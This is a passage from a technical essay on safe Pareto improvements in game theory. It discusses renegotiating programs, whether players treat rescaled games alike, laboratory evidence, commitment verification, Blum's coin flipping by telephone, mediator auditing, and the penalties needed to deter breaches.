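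#### Why the guarantee goes no higher

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé show that players who can renegotiate repeatedly may still fail to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, even if every round has to make both players better off. Suppose each player believes that the other will probably concede almost everything in the last round. Each then makes only tiny concessions while waiting for the other to do so. If both are wrong, they finish barely above the minimum, no matter how many rounds they had.

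The players' beliefs in this example satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so those assumptions cannot support a higher guarantee. Earlier work by the economists Rabin and Santos derived the same minimum for players who know each other's strategies exactly, and the newer result also holds when players are mistaken about those strategies.

### What the programs need to read

Renegotiation relies on readable code because a program has to detect that the other one renegotiates, calculate what the two defaults would have done, and, for the guaranteed minimum, determine how the other program's set depends on its own. Macé and colleagues also require that the players choose their programs independently and that every commitment is fully credible.

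An opponent can also use a player's code to check whether she makes higher demands because he takes part in the SPI, which DiGiovanni considers important. To do this, he runs her program against a version of his own that does not take part. If her demands stay the same, her program satisfies what DiGiovanni calls *participation independence*. But her program can pass this test even if the prospect of an SPI made her more aggressive. For example, she might demand 60% of a prize from everyone, but would have demanded only 50% had she known in advance that he would not take part. DiGiovanni leaves open whether opponents should also insist on ruling out this kind of increase.

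Promises that onlookers can check only after play cannot reproduce the whole scheme, because replacing a failed outcome is a form of default remapping and relies on the code to reveal the default. If the drivers in Chicken used tokens instead, even a promise of the minimum of 1 if both dared would leave them no reason to swerve, as with the softened crashes in earlier sections.

Announcing sets of token games could still help such players choose between SPIs. Each player could give a notary a sealed list of the token games she would accept. The players would also jointly promise to play a game that is on every list, chosen by a published rule, or the original game if there is none. Onlookers could later check the lists, the choice and the play without reading anybody's code. The players would agree more often than if each could name only one token game, but their lists might still not overlap.

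To guarantee a minimum, the lists would have to depend on each other, so the players would need to write them as rules that the notary could run. Such rules would be a simple kind of readable code, so the objection about exploitation would apply again. The minimum might also be small. With two players, each player's minimum equals what they gain at the other's favourite SPI. In the random games with contested transfer SPIs, this averaged 9% of a player's best possible gain.

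## Whether equivalent games are played alike

An isomorphism SPI is safe only if the players play a rescaled game as they would have played the original. Suppose the two countries in the Seaway Dispute would have shared control by default, for a payoff of 2 each. If the token game leads both to announce Token PN instead, each gets −4. The payoff table cannot rule this out, so the players need a reason to believe it won't happen.

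### Why rescaling should make no difference

Suppose Country 1 thinks that Country 2 will send its navy with probability q. In the original game, sending its own navy is worth 3 − 13q more to Country 1 than making an announcement. The token game turns each payoff v into 0.6v + 2, so Token PN is worth 1.8 − 7.8q more than Token PA. This difference is 0.6 times the first, so the two always have the same sign, and Country 1's best choice in the token game matches its best choice in the original game whatever it believes about Country 2.

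The same holds for any positive affine transformation. If an action has an expected payoff of E in the old game, its counterpart has mE + b in the new one. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive m and adding the same b does not change how the actions compare. Best replies, dominance and equilibria depend on these comparisons, so they are the same in both games.

The argument so far assumes that players hold the same beliefs about each other in both games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think this is plausible because the strategic structure those beliefs concern is unchanged. The assumption is less secure when a game has several equilibria. Something other than the payoffs must then determine which one the players reach, and the assumption holds only if it does so in the same way in both games.

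Signing an SPI gives the other player no reason to change his beliefs, because an SPI is worth signing whatever the signer expects. Her choice among several SPIs can reveal more about her expectations. A country that is sure of winning the seaway prefers the transformation 1.08v + 0.8 to 0.6v + 2, so if it proposes the first, its rival may infer that it intends to send its navy. The countries can avoid this by letting a mediator or a published rule choose the SPI without any input on which one they prefer.

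### Which schemes depend on the assumption

| Scheme | Does its safety depend on the assumption? |
|---|---|
| Any simple SPI, such as an agreement on one outcome | No, because every new outcome is at least as good as every old one |
| Disarmament, if the SPI is not simple | Yes |
| Token games, with or without payments, if the SPI is not simple | Yes |
| Delegates with altered goals, if the SPI is not simple | Yes, but it concerns how the delegates play |
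| One player remapping her default, if the SPI is not simple | Yes, in a modified form that concerns only the other players |
| All players remapping their defaults | No, because the defaults and the promise together determine the outcome |

Players who reject the assumption therefore lose some schemes entirely and keep others only where a single agreement is enough. In the random games from the previous section, they would lose about a sixth of the SPIs from plain token games and more than three-quarters of those from token games with transfers.

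### Lotteries, stakes and labels

A token game may replace a guaranteed outcome with a lottery. In the Seaway Dispute, for example, the winner's payoff of 5 becomes a two-in-three chance of 8 and a one-in-three chance of −1. The winning country values the lottery and the guaranteed 5 equally if the payoffs in the table already reflect its attitude to risk.

If the table contains sums of money, the country may value the lottery differently. Suppose each country minds a loss twice as much as it likes a gain of the same size. The lottery is then worth only 4.67 to the winner, who would prefer the default. Countries that know this about themselves can change −1 to −2 and −10 to −20 in the table and look for an SPI in the corrected game. One exists here, since a 70% chance of FN/FA and a 30% chance of FA/FN would give the winner 5 and the loser 1.

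This repair does not work for people whose choices fit no expected-utility function, for example because they give small probabilities too much weight. They can avoid the lotteries with disarmament or a pure token game, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld note delivers its payoffs exactly. But they would still be uncertain what the other player will do, and they might handle that uncertainty differently once the payoffs have changed.

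#### A milder war

In the token game, war gives each country −4 instead of −10, and backing down before a navy gives 2 instead of 0. Fighting is therefore worse than backing down by 6 instead of 10, while winning is better than sharing control by 1.8 instead of 3. Both differences shrink by 40%, so sending a navy is worthwhile at the same odds as before, even though war is less harmful.

This reply works for countries that always choose the better action, however small its advantage. Real decision-makers may be more careless when less is at stake. Under the logit rule, a common model of such mistakes, the odds of choosing an action grow exponentially with its advantage. In one version, the odds are about 20 to 1 for an advantage of 3 but only about 6 to 1 for an advantage of 1.8.

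If both countries follow this version of the rule and correctly anticipate each other's mistakes, we calculate that each sends its navy 29.7% of the time in the original game and chooses the matching token 32.5% of the time. The chance of a clash rises from 8.8% to 10.5%, but each country's average payoff still increases from 1.15 to 2.57, close to the 2.69 it would get if play did not change. However, the scheme no longer protects a country that would have won by default and now ends up in a clash.

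A country's willingness to accept this risk depends on how much it expects to gain. A country that is certain of winning gains nothing from the transformation 0.6v + 2, so any doubt about the assumption is a reason to refuse. The transformation 1.08v + 0.8 raises its payoff from 5 to 6.2, so the country would benefit on average if the chance of the change turning its victory into a war were below about 7%.

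#### Names and customs

Players often coordinate using information that the payoff table leaves out. Two friends who lose each other in a city may both go to its most famous landmark, an example of what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Two games with equivalent payoffs can have different focal points.

This could defeat the disarmament in the altered temptation game. Suppose custom leads the players to T1/C1 by default, for payoffs of 4 and 2. After Player 1 gives up her T actions, a different custom might lead them to R2/F2, for payoffs of 3 and 5, leaving her worse off by 1. A token game is easier to protect against this because the players can name the tokens after the original actions. Real actions are harder to rename, since the players may already associate R1 and R2 with past play.

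Naming the tokens also helps when there is more than one isomorphism. As the background section explained, all isomorphisms between two games have the same effect on payoffs, so a token SPI is safe whichever one the players follow, provided they follow the same one. In the heads-or-tails game, matching gives the players 4 and 0, and differing gives them 0 and 3. The token game raised Player 1's payoff from differing to 2 and changed nothing else. If both players swap heads and tails, they still match whenever they would have matched, but if only one swaps, they differ instead and Player 1 gets 2 instead of 4. Calling the tokens "heads" and "tails" makes this mismatch less likely.

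For one-sided default remapping, following the same isomorphism is not enough, as the earlier example of ties showed.

### Evidence from the laboratory

Experimenters can test the assumption by raising or lowering every payoff in a game by the same amount and seeing whether people play differently. In *Loss-Avoidance and Forward Induction in Experimental Coordination Games*, Cachon and Camerer (1996) had subjects play a game with several equilibria, some better for everybody than others. The subjects at first settled on inefficient ones. Cachon and Camerer then lowered every payoff by charging a fee large enough that those equilibria lost money, and the subjects coordinated on better ones.

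When the fee was optional, standard game theory could explain the improvement through forward induction. Someone who chooses to pay presumably expects to earn the money back, so the others can infer that she will aim for a profitable equilibrium. This reasoning does not apply to a compulsory fee, which everyone pays whatever they expect, yet coordination improved in that case too. Cachon and Camerer concluded that the subjects expected one another to avoid strategies that always lose money.

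Loss avoidance improved coordination in a median-effort game, in which players choose how much effort to make and their payoffs depend on the group's median. In a minimum-effort game, where payoffs depend on the lowest effort in the group, it did so only when forward induction also applied. *Payoff levels, loss avoidance, and equilibrium selection in the Stag Hunt* reports that behaviour also varied with the level of payoffs in the Stag Hunt, a simpler game.

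An invented Stag Hunt shows how this could make an SPI harmful. Two hunters get 10 each if both hunt the stag, a hunter who hunts it alone gets 0, and a hunter who hunts hares always gets 4. Now charge each of them 5:

| Hunter's choice and result | With the fee | After a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Stag, joined by the other | 5 | 10 |
| Stag, alone | −5 | 0 |
| Hare | −1 | 4 |

Refunding the fee turns every payoff v into v + 5, so it should be an SPI on the game with the fee. In both games, hunting the stag is better if the other hunter is more than 40% likely to join in. But with the fee, hunting hares always loses money, so the hunters may avoid it and get 5 each from the stag. After the refund, both might hunt hares and get 4 each, in which case they would have been better off keeping the fee.

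Defenders of the assumption could reply that the laboratory games were isomorphic only in money. If people dislike losses in particular, subtracting 5 from their earnings changes their preferences between gambles, so the games are not isomorphic in the sense the theory requires. The assumption may then still hold, but this doesn't help someone designing an SPI who knows only the sums of money. The reply also leaves out part of what Cachon and Camerer found, which they explain by what people expect of others. Even a player with no special dislike of losses would change her choice if she expected everyone else to avoid losing strategies. Zero then works as a focal point, and correcting her own payoffs would not remove it.

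Ispano and Schwardmann (2016), in *Cooperating over losses and competing over gains*, found a related effect in the traveler's dilemma, where two players each claim a sum, both receive the lower claim, and the lower claimant gets a bonus at the other's expense. Subjects cooperated substantially more over losses than over gains. The best explanation was that people's attitudes to risk and their strategic sophistication both depended on a reference point. A designer might be able to include attitudes to risk in the payoffs. A change in how far people reason ahead is harder to deal with, and could also undermine the first assumption, because players may need several steps of reasoning to eliminate dominated actions.

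These experiments count against treating the assumption as a general law of behaviour, but they bear only indirectly on the disputes that need isomorphism SPIs. In a Stag Hunt, both players have the same favourite outcome and can agree on it, whereas in Chicken they have different favourites, and wanting to avoid losing money does not lead them both to the same one. If the payoff is 1 for swerving while the other dares and −9 for a crash, avoiding possible losses would lead both drivers to swerve, but each would still prefer to be the one who dares.

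Some schemes also change the payoffs much less than others. In the Demand Game, the delegates with altered goals pursue the same payoff numbers as they would by default, and only their countries' payoffs improve. If drivers in Chicken sell their surplus to an outsider and do not learn the price, they choose their tokens knowing only that every payoff has increased by the same unknown amount. They still see the original numbers, although a driver's −9 now represents a large payment instead of a crash. The assumption that they play equivalent games alike is less demanding here than it would be if some payoffs had changed from losses to gains.

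### Reasoning from other assumptions

Players who doubt the isomorphism assumption can replace it with one they trust more. In their 2025 paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer treat each game as a variable whose value is the outcome the players would reach. Each assumption is a list of permitted pairs of outcomes for two games. Together, the variables and lists form what computer scientists call a *binary constraint structure*. One game is a safe improvement on another if its outcome is at least as good as the other's in every combination of outcomes that the lists permit.

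The laboratory findings can be put in this form. For example, one could assume that hunters who would hunt the stag together when there is a fee may hunt either the stag or hares together after a refund. The refund is then no longer a safe improvement, because a payoff of 5 can become 4.

#### An improvement without isomorphism

Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which the new game is not isomorphic to the old one. Each player chooses High or Low:

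| Player 1's action / Player 2's action | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| High / High | 8, 8 | 9, 8 |
| High / Low | 0, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Low / High | 4, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Low / Low | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |

Player 1's payoffs of 4 and 7 stay the same while her 8 becomes 9, which no affine transformation can do. But every change makes High more attractive or Low less attractive. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume that a player who would have chosen High still does, while a player who would have chosen Low may now choose either.

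This assumption alone does not make the new game safe. Two players who would both have chosen Low might now choose differently from each other, and one of them would get 1 instead of 7. If we also assume that players always reach an equilibrium in which neither randomises, these mismatches cannot happen. High/High then stays High/High, Low/Low becomes either Low/Low or High/High, and nobody is worse off.

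This conclusion depends on a strong assumption about equilibrium, which Oesterheld and Conitzer find questionable in games with several equilibria and include mainly as an illustration. They state their assumption about High and Low only for two-player games in which each player has two actions and one equilibrium is better for both players than the other, so it does not apply to Chicken.

#### What simple rules can find

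An analyst can derive conclusions by chaining and reversing correspondences, as in the background section, and by combining two correspondences between the same games. If one limits the new outcome to x or y, and the other limits it to y or z, the outcome must be y. Applying these rules until nothing changes takes polynomial time, because n games with at most m outcomes each have at most n²m² pairs of outcomes to rule out, and every pass except the last rules out at least one.

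The rules can miss conclusions that follow from the assumptions. For example, if four games have the same three possible outcomes, it is contradictory to assume that no two of the games end alike. But any three of the games can satisfy this assumption, so rules that cover only three games at a time don't reveal the contradiction. Oesterheld and Conitzer build on this example to construct consistent assumptions that imply a safe improvement the rules can't derive. Rules that cover any larger fixed number of correspondences at once would have the same problem, since a similar example could be built with more games.

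The general problem is co-NP-complete, so rules that run in polynomial time cannot find every safe improvement unless all NP-complete problems have efficient solutions. The search for a counterexample makes the problem hard, because deciding whether any way of playing all the games fits a given set of lists is itself NP-complete. The problem remains co-NP-complete even if the games are small and the assumptions include the two standard ones. The difficult cases involve additional assumptions about which equilibrium players select in different games, and these would require knowledge of context, such as focal points. An analyst who includes such knowledge may therefore make the problem much harder.

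The rules do find every safe improvement if the assumptions are *max-closed*. This means that the outcomes of each game can be ordered so that whenever x₁ may go with y₁ and x₂ may go with y₂, the higher of x₁ and x₂ may also go with the higher of y₁ and y₂. The order need not reflect anyone's preferences. The assumptions about dominance, isomorphism, equilibrium, and High and Low are all max-closed, together or separately. This includes a version of the isomorphism assumption in which each player may follow a different isomorphism.

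Under a weaker condition, some outcomes are not ranked against each other, but any two have a lowest outcome that ranks at least as high as both. Applying the rules may then miss a safe improvement, but it still shows whether a set of assumptions is contradictory. An analyst can therefore assume that a change leaves somebody worse off and check for a contradiction. If every such case produces one, the change is safe, and the whole procedure still takes polynomial time.

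These efficient methods need an explicit list of games and correspondences. Listing the correspondences between isomorphic games requires finding the isomorphisms, which is as hard as the problem from the section on disarmament. The list of games can also be enormous, and for delegates with altered goals it is infinite, because the principals can assign any payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any safe improvement implied by infinitely many games and assumptions already follows from a finite number of them. They use this to strengthen their earlier result about delegation. Deciding whether an SPI exists remains NP-complete when one counts every improvement the assumptions imply, including any that step-by-step reasoning might have missed.

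## What an observer must see to check each promise

An observer needs different evidence to check each kind of commitment, as the table shows.

| Commitment | What the players promise | What an observer has to see | Who can see it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Not to use certain actions | The action each player took | The other player and anyone watching | Why a player chose one permitted action over another |
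| Token game without lotteries | To carry out one fixed outcome for each pair of tokens | The tokens and the real actions | Anyone, if the players reveal their tokens in public | Any secret agreement about which tokens to announce |
| Token game with lotteries | To carry out the outcome that a shared draw selects | The tokens, the draw and the real actions | Anyone, if the draw is public | Whether the players rigged the draw together |
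| Default remapping | To act as a stated function of the default | Evidence of the default, and the real action | Anyone with access to that evidence | Whether the player would really have followed that default |
| Burning | To destroy a stated amount after certain tokens | The tokens, the real actions and the destruction | Witnesses to the destruction | Whether the player later gets the money back |
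| Transfers | To pay another player after certain tokens | The tokens, the real actions and the payment | The payee, and outsiders with access to the accounts | Secret refunds |
| Outside sale | To carry out an outcome with the highest total and make the agreed payments | The tokens, the real actions, the payments and the price | The players, the buyer and the escrow agent | Bribes, leaked prices and earlier side deals |

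Disarmament is the easiest promise to check, and sometimes the other player doesn't need to see the forbidden action. In the temptation game, Player 1 promises not to play T1 or T2. If Player 2 responds with F1 or F2, he gets 0 after a T action and at least 2 after an R action, so he can tell from his own payoff whether she kept her word. If luck also affected his payoff, he would need to see her move.

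A player who is owed a transfer will notice if it does not arrive and has a reason to complain. A promise to burn money has no recipient who would notice if it were broken, so the contract has to name a witness.

The outside sale is the hardest promise to check because its safety depends partly on certain things not happening. For example, Sauerberg and Oesterheld require the price to stay secret until after play. An escrow agent can later prove what the price was, but she can't prove that she kept it from the drivers until play was over.

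### Why a private lottery leaves no evidence

Suppose a driver promises to dare with probability 1/6, and then dares. She may have rolled a die in private and got a six, or she may have ignored her promise. Both of her possible actions have positive probability under the promise, so an observer cannot detect a breach from a single race.

Repetition helps only a little. In 60 races she should dare about 10 times. If she secretly dares a quarter of the time, she will dare about 15 times, but an honest driver would dare 15 or more times in about 6% of such series. She could also get the frequency right without ever rolling a die, by daring exactly 10 times and picking the races in which she expects her opponent to swerve.

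A public draw solves this. If a referee rolls the die in front of everyone and the driver has promised to dare on a six and swerve otherwise, each roll determines what she must do, and onlookers can see a breach even in the first race. The cloudy-day rule in the section on disarmament works the same way because anyone can check the weather.

The lotteries in the Seaway Dispute need a shared draw for the same reason. If Country 1 ran the draw alone and reported the result, it could always claim that the draw had selected FN/FA, which gives it 8 instead of −1.

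Sauerberg and Oesterheld nevertheless count a leader's commitment to a randomised strategy as ex post verifiable. It is verifiable only if the leader uses a draw that others can check. A public roll before the race would reveal her next action to her opponent, so she needs a draw whose result she can see privately beforehand and prove afterwards. A method for flipping coins by telephone, described below, provides one.

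### Playing a token game step by step

If the countries in the Seaway Dispute are too far apart to turn over their papers together, they can use a cryptographic version of a sealed envelope. Sauerberg and Oesterheld mention such methods without setting out a full procedure, but the countries could proceed as follows:

1. **Seal.** Each country chooses a token and a random whole number from 0 to 29, and publishes both in sealed form.
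2. **Open.** Once both sealed messages are public, each country reveals its contents, and anyone can check them against the seal.
3. **Draw.** The countries add their numbers and subtract 30 if the total is 30 or more.
4. **Look up.** The contract assigns each result to an outcome. After Token PN/Token PA, for example, 0 to 19 means FN/FA and 20 to 29 means FA/FN.
5. **Act.** Each country carries out its part of that outcome.

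Suppose Country 1 sealed Token PN and 17, and Country 2 sealed Token PA and 25. The total is 42, so the draw is 12 and selects FN/FA. If Country 2 does anything other than FA, it has visibly broken its promise.

Thirty numbers are enough because the promised lotteries use only halves, thirds and fifths. The draw is fair if at least one country picks its number at random and neither knows the other's number when it chooses. For example, if Country 1 picks at random, all 30 results are equally likely whatever number Country 2 has sealed.

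### Hiding and binding

Cryptographers call the sealed message a *commitment scheme*. It must be *hiding*, meaning that the recipient cannot learn the contents before the sender opens it. Otherwise, Country 2 could choose its token after reading Country 1's. It must also be *binding*, meaning that the sender cannot open it to reveal anything other than what she sealed, or Country 2 could change its token after Country 1 opened.

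One common method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. A country publishes the fingerprint of a text containing its token, its number and a long random string, and later reveals the text. Without the random string, its rival could calculate the fingerprints of all 60 combinations of token and number and see which one matched.

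Hiding and binding do not prevent copying. Country 2 could publish an exact copy of Country 1's sealed message, wait for Country 1 to open it, and then reveal the same contents. Without breaking the seal, Country 2 would ensure that the tokens always matched and the sum of the two numbers was always even. Requiring each country to include its name in the sealed text exposes an exact copy. *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss* (Chung, Guo and colleagues, 2018) uses *non-malleable* commitments for a related protocol. These also stop a player from turning someone else's sealed message into a related one of her own.

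### Flipping a coin by telephone

In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) imagined a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin for the car. If Alice flips the coin and tells Bob that he has lost, he has no reason to believe her.

In Blum's solution, Bob multiplies two large primes, each of which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and sends Alice the product n. She picks a random number x below n and sends him the remainder when x² is divided by n. Four such numbers give the same remainder, and they fall into two pairs. Anyone who knows one of the numbers can quickly calculate which pair it belongs to, but the remainder gives Bob no information about which pair contains x. He guesses the pair, then Alice reveals x, and he wins if he guessed right.

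In a small example, n = 7 × 11 = 77. If Alice picks 9, she sends Bob 4, the remainder when 9² = 81 is divided by 77. The squares of 2, 68 and 75 leave the same remainder. The Jacobi symbol is −1 for 2 and 75 and +1 for 9 and 68, so Bob has to guess its sign for Alice's number. If he guessed whether her number was odd or even instead, she could change the answer by replacing 9 with 77 − 9 = 68. This replacement doesn't change the Jacobi symbol.

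Hiding is perfect here, because both pairs are equally likely and no amount of computing power would help Bob tell which one contains Alice's number. Binding depends on n being hard to factor. To cheat, Alice would need a number from each pair, and anyone who can find both can factor n. For example, if she had 9 and 2, their difference would be 7, one of Bob's secret primes. Blum used primes of 80 digits and assumed that nobody could factor their product in a reasonable time.

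Bob might also cheat by choosing an n for which all four numbers have the same sign. Alice can test for this by asking him for numbers with particular squares and randomly chosen signs. With such an n he has only an even chance of answering each request, so his chance of passing 80 requests would be 1 in 2⁸⁰.

Both parties sign their important messages, so a victim can prove cheating to a judge. Blum wanted the judge's procedure to be exact enough for a computer to carry out. He also set a time limit of five years, because by then someone might have factored n. Alice could then fool the judge by producing whichever number suited her, unless she had also signed the message revealing x.

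Alice learns the result as soon as Bob guesses, while Bob learns nothing until she reveals x. The driver with the private lottery needs this kind of draw. Her opponent can flip three coins to her this way, with eight equally likely results. She dares on one result, swerves on five, and goes on to another three coins on the other two. After the race she reveals her numbers, and anyone can check whether she followed her instructions.

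### Walking away from a bad result

Whoever learns the result first can refuse to continue. If Alice sees that she has lost the car, she can hang up. If Bob then had to flip a coin on his own to settle the matter, she would win three times in four, because she would keep every win and get a second chance after every loss.

The same problem can ruin a token game. Suppose the countries announce Token PN and Token PA, and Country 2 opens last. It already knows Country 1's token and number, so it can work out the result before deciding whether to open. If the draw selects FN/FA, Country 2 gets −1 by continuing. If its silence cancels the contract and the countries return to their default, PN/PA, it gets 0, so it stays silent whenever it loses the draw. Country 1 then expects 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × (−1) = 3, less than the 5 it would get with no contract.

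*Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proved that no exchange of messages can completely remove this problem if the remaining party must always produce a result. *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* (Moran, Naor and Segev) states that if the parties always agree when both are honest, one of them can shift the other's coin away from 50% by at least 1/(8r + 2) in a protocol with r rounds. With ten rounds, this is about 1.2 percentage points. The cheat can do this without breaking any code, by following the protocol and choosing when to quit.

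A party's fallback result in the proof is the result it would use if the other party quit at that moment. Before any messages, the two fallback results are independent, so they match half the time unless one is already biased. At the end they always match. The parties update their fallback results 2r times over r rounds, so each update must raise the chance of a match by 1/(4r) on average.

Suppose Alice's fallback result is more likely to match Bob's next one than his current one. If hers is heads, she sends one more message and then quits, leaving Bob with his next result. If hers is tails, she quits at once, leaving him with his current one. The shifts in Bob's coin from this plan and from the same plan with heads and tails exchanged add up to the increase in the chance of a match, so at least one plan shifts it by at least half that amount. Half of 1/(4r) is 1/(8r), and including the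 case in which someone quits at the start gives Cleve's figure.

Repeating the toss reduces the bias. In a protocol that Cleve describes, the parties take turns flipping many coins and the majority decides, so quitting matters only when the count is close. With 101 coins, we calculate that a party who considers quitting only at the last one can raise her chance of winning from 50% to about 52%. The bias shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. Moran and colleagues found a method with a lower bias, at most about 1/(4r) for r rounds, which is roughly twice Cleve's minimum. It hides which round is decisive, so a party has learned nothing useful before that round and can no longer change the result after it.

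If an SPI has no margin, even a small bias can leave a player worse off than by default. The transformation 0.6v + 2 gives the winner of the Seaway Dispute exactly the 5 it would have got by default, so losing one percentage point of its two-thirds chance would leave it with 4.91. The countries could instead use 0.8v + 1.5, which gives the winner 5.5, or 5.41 after the same shift. But the bias would also change the token payoffs slightly, so the two games would no longer be exactly isomorphic.

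### Making refusal costly

Cleve's bound implies that a cheat can bias the coin, but not necessarily in the direction she wants. If Alice automatically loses the car when she hangs up, she can still affect the result, but only by giving Bob the car. Chung and colleagues call this *weak fairness* and point out that Blum's original protocol achieves it. Weak fairness suits contracts, which can treat silence as a breach and specify the consequences.

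The countries could agree that if one of them fails to open its message by the deadline, it must submit to the other's full claim, for a payoff of −1. A country that lost a draw between FN/FA and FA/FN would then never gain by staying silent. After two naval claims, however, a country would still gain by staying silent if the draw selected war, which is worth −10, so the silent country would also need to pay a fine of more than 9. The contract already needs a penalty of more than 11 to make the loser of a draw obey, and the same penalty would be large enough to deter silence.

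Each player could pay a deposit before sealing their message and lose the deposit if they do not open the message. A court could also order a reluctant player to finish. Blum gives his judge this power because either party might dislike the result and claim that a message never arrived.

An observer still has to know who stopped. Moran and colleagues note that a cheating player may control the communication line and cut off an honest one. If the players post their messages on a public board, such as a blockchain, everyone can see whose message is missing.

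A trusted public source of randomness removes the players' control over the draw. The contract could name a foreign lottery whose numbers come out after the tokens are sealed. A player can still refuse to open her token, so the deadline and the penalty remain necessary. If the players don't trust any single source, they can add the results of several, and the total is fair as long as at least one source is fair and independent of the others.

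#### When both players want to cheat

Blum's protocol protects each party from cheating by the other, but some token results also need protection against the two colluding. After two announcements of Token PN, for example, both countries would rather share control than fight. They can secretly agree on numbers whose total selects shared control, then seal and open them as usual. The record looks the same as an honest one, and neither country has a reason to complain.

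As the section on token games explained, the scheme is not safe if the countries expect to avoid the promised war. If they seal their numbers along with their tokens, collusion is harder because they don't yet know which lottery will apply, but they can still agree on suitable numbers in advance. A token game that threatens both players with a bad result therefore needs a draw that neither controls.

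#### More than two players

With more players, groups can cheat together. Chung and colleagues consider players who each bet on one of two results. An SPI would need what they call *maximin fairness*, which means that an honest player's expected payoff does not fall even if everyone else colludes against her. They prove that this is impossible if at least two players bet on each result, even when players can cheat only by quitting early.

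Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences*, let players value the possible results in any way, as players in a token game would. They construct protocols in which even a majority coalition gains nothing by deviating. This removes the motive for selfish cheating, but it does not rule out deviations that hurt an honest player without benefiting the coalition.

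### Checking the person who runs the game

The players may prefer to give their tokens to a mediator, who then has to be honest too. Economists have studied this problem in auctions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the sealed bids are 100 and 60, the auctioneer can charge the winner 95 by claiming that was the second bid, and she has no way of knowing that he lied.

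According to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), Akbarpour and Li call a mechanism *credible* if the auctioneer cannot gain from any deviation that no bidder would detect alone. *Multi-item Non-truthful Auctions Achieve Good Revenue* (2020) describes such a deviation as one with an "innocent explanation" for what each bidder sees. These explanations can contradict each other, because under the definition bidders cannot compare what they see.

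Akbarpour and Li proved that no sealed-bid auction of a single item can at once be credible, maximise revenue and give bidders a reason to bid honestly. A first-price auction is credible because the winner pays her own bid, but it gives her a reason to bid less than the item is worth to her. An ascending auction can meet all three requirements, but its bids are not sealed. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) finds that if the seller has private information, such as her own costs, no sealed-bid format is both credible and optimal for her. Even in a first-price auction, she can then gain by manipulating the reserve price, the lowest bid she will accept.

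A mediator could cheat in the same way when drivers in Chicken sell their surplus to an outsider. Suppose Player 1 announces Token Dare and Player 2 announces Token Swerve. The contract then requires both to swerve and Player 2 to pay 2 to Player 1. The mediator, who handles the payments, tells Player 1 that both announced Token Dare, so she gives him 12 to pass on to the buyer. He tells Player 2 the truth and collects 2 from him. Both drivers swerve as promised, and the mediator keeps the 14. Player 1 ends up with −9 instead of 5. Neither driver alone has seen anything inconsistent with the contract, but they would discover the fraud if they compared tokens.

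Sauerberg and Oesterheld cite work by Grigoryan and Möller on *auditability*, which is about whether groups of participants can tell afterwards that someone did not carry out a mechanism faithfully, even when no individual can. In the example, a group of two is enough to detect this. With ten players, a mediator could lie to one player about another's token, and the lie might stay hidden until those two happened to talk.

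Publishing more information can let people check results themselves. *Allocating with Priorities and Quotas* (2022) discusses publishing the thresholds used to allocate places, so that a rejected applicant can compare her priority with the cutoff. In a token game, the mediator could publish all the tokens and the draw. Each player could then confirm that her token was correct and work out what everyone had to do. But if players treat isomorphic games alike, their tokens also show how they would have played the original game. A country that announces Token PN reveals that it was ready to send its navy, which it may want to hide from its other neighbours.

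## When breaches are missed, unpunished or found too late

The players in the earlier sections keep every promise that an observer could check. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that the countries in the Seaway Dispute could let others verify whether they carried out the result of the draw, and then assume that the countries do carry it out. They mention courts and reputational damage as possible means of enforcement, but don't model either. Their follow-up paper again assumes joint, binding commitments.

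No published work on SPIs appears to calculate what happens when observers miss some breaches. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies the related case of programs with only partial information about each other before play. In its Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more information made more cooperation sustainable. The paper does not consider SPIs or checks made after play. The calculations in the rest of this section are our own.

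### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a player gains g by breaking a promise. Observers notice the breach with probability p, and she then suffers a penalty L. Breaking the promise changes her expected payoff by g − pL, so she has no reason to do it if

g ≤ pL.

At equality she is indifferent, so a cautious contract would set the penalty slightly higher.

In the Seaway Dispute, the gain depends on which outcome the draw selects:

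| Promised outcome | Who is tempted | Payoff from complying | Payoff from the best breach | Gain | Penalty needed if p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FN/FA | The country that has to play FA | −1 | 10, by playing PA | 11 | 22 |
| FN/FA | The country that has to play FN | 8 | 10, by playing PA or PN | 2 | 4 |
| PA/PA | Either country | 2 | 5, by playing PN | 3 | 6 |
| PN/PN | Either country | −10 | 0, by playing PA | 10 | 20 |

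The largest temptation to breach is 11. A penalty of 11 is enough if observers notice every breach, but it has to be 22 if they notice half and 110 if they notice one in ten. If the penalty can't exceed 30, observers have to notice at least 37% of breaches.

A breach may go unpunished even if it is noticed. If observers notice 80% of breaches and a court punishes half of those, p is effectively 40% and the penalty has to be 27.5. A victim may also decide not to impose sanctions that would hurt its own economy, since sanctions cannot undo the breach. The countries can reduce this problem by paying deposits to a third party in advance, so that the victim doesn't have to impose the penalty itself.

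The condition g ≤ pL also assumes that each country expects the other to comply. Suppose the draw selects FN/FA and the expected penalty pL is 11.2. If each country expects the other to comply, both do. But if each expects the other to make a partial claim, complying yields −10. A country that breaks its promise too returns to the default game, where the mixed equilibrium is worth about 1.5 to it, or about −9.7 after the expected penalty. This is slightly better than −10, so both countries may break their promises because each expects the other to. This cannot happen if the expected penalty is above 12, because only compliance remains after dominated actions are removed.

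### What a breach costs the other player

Even a large penalty will not prevent every breach. A leader may misjudge her chance of escaping the penalty, or a naval commander may disobey orders. Despite this risk, an SPI has to leave the other country at least as well off as it would be by default.

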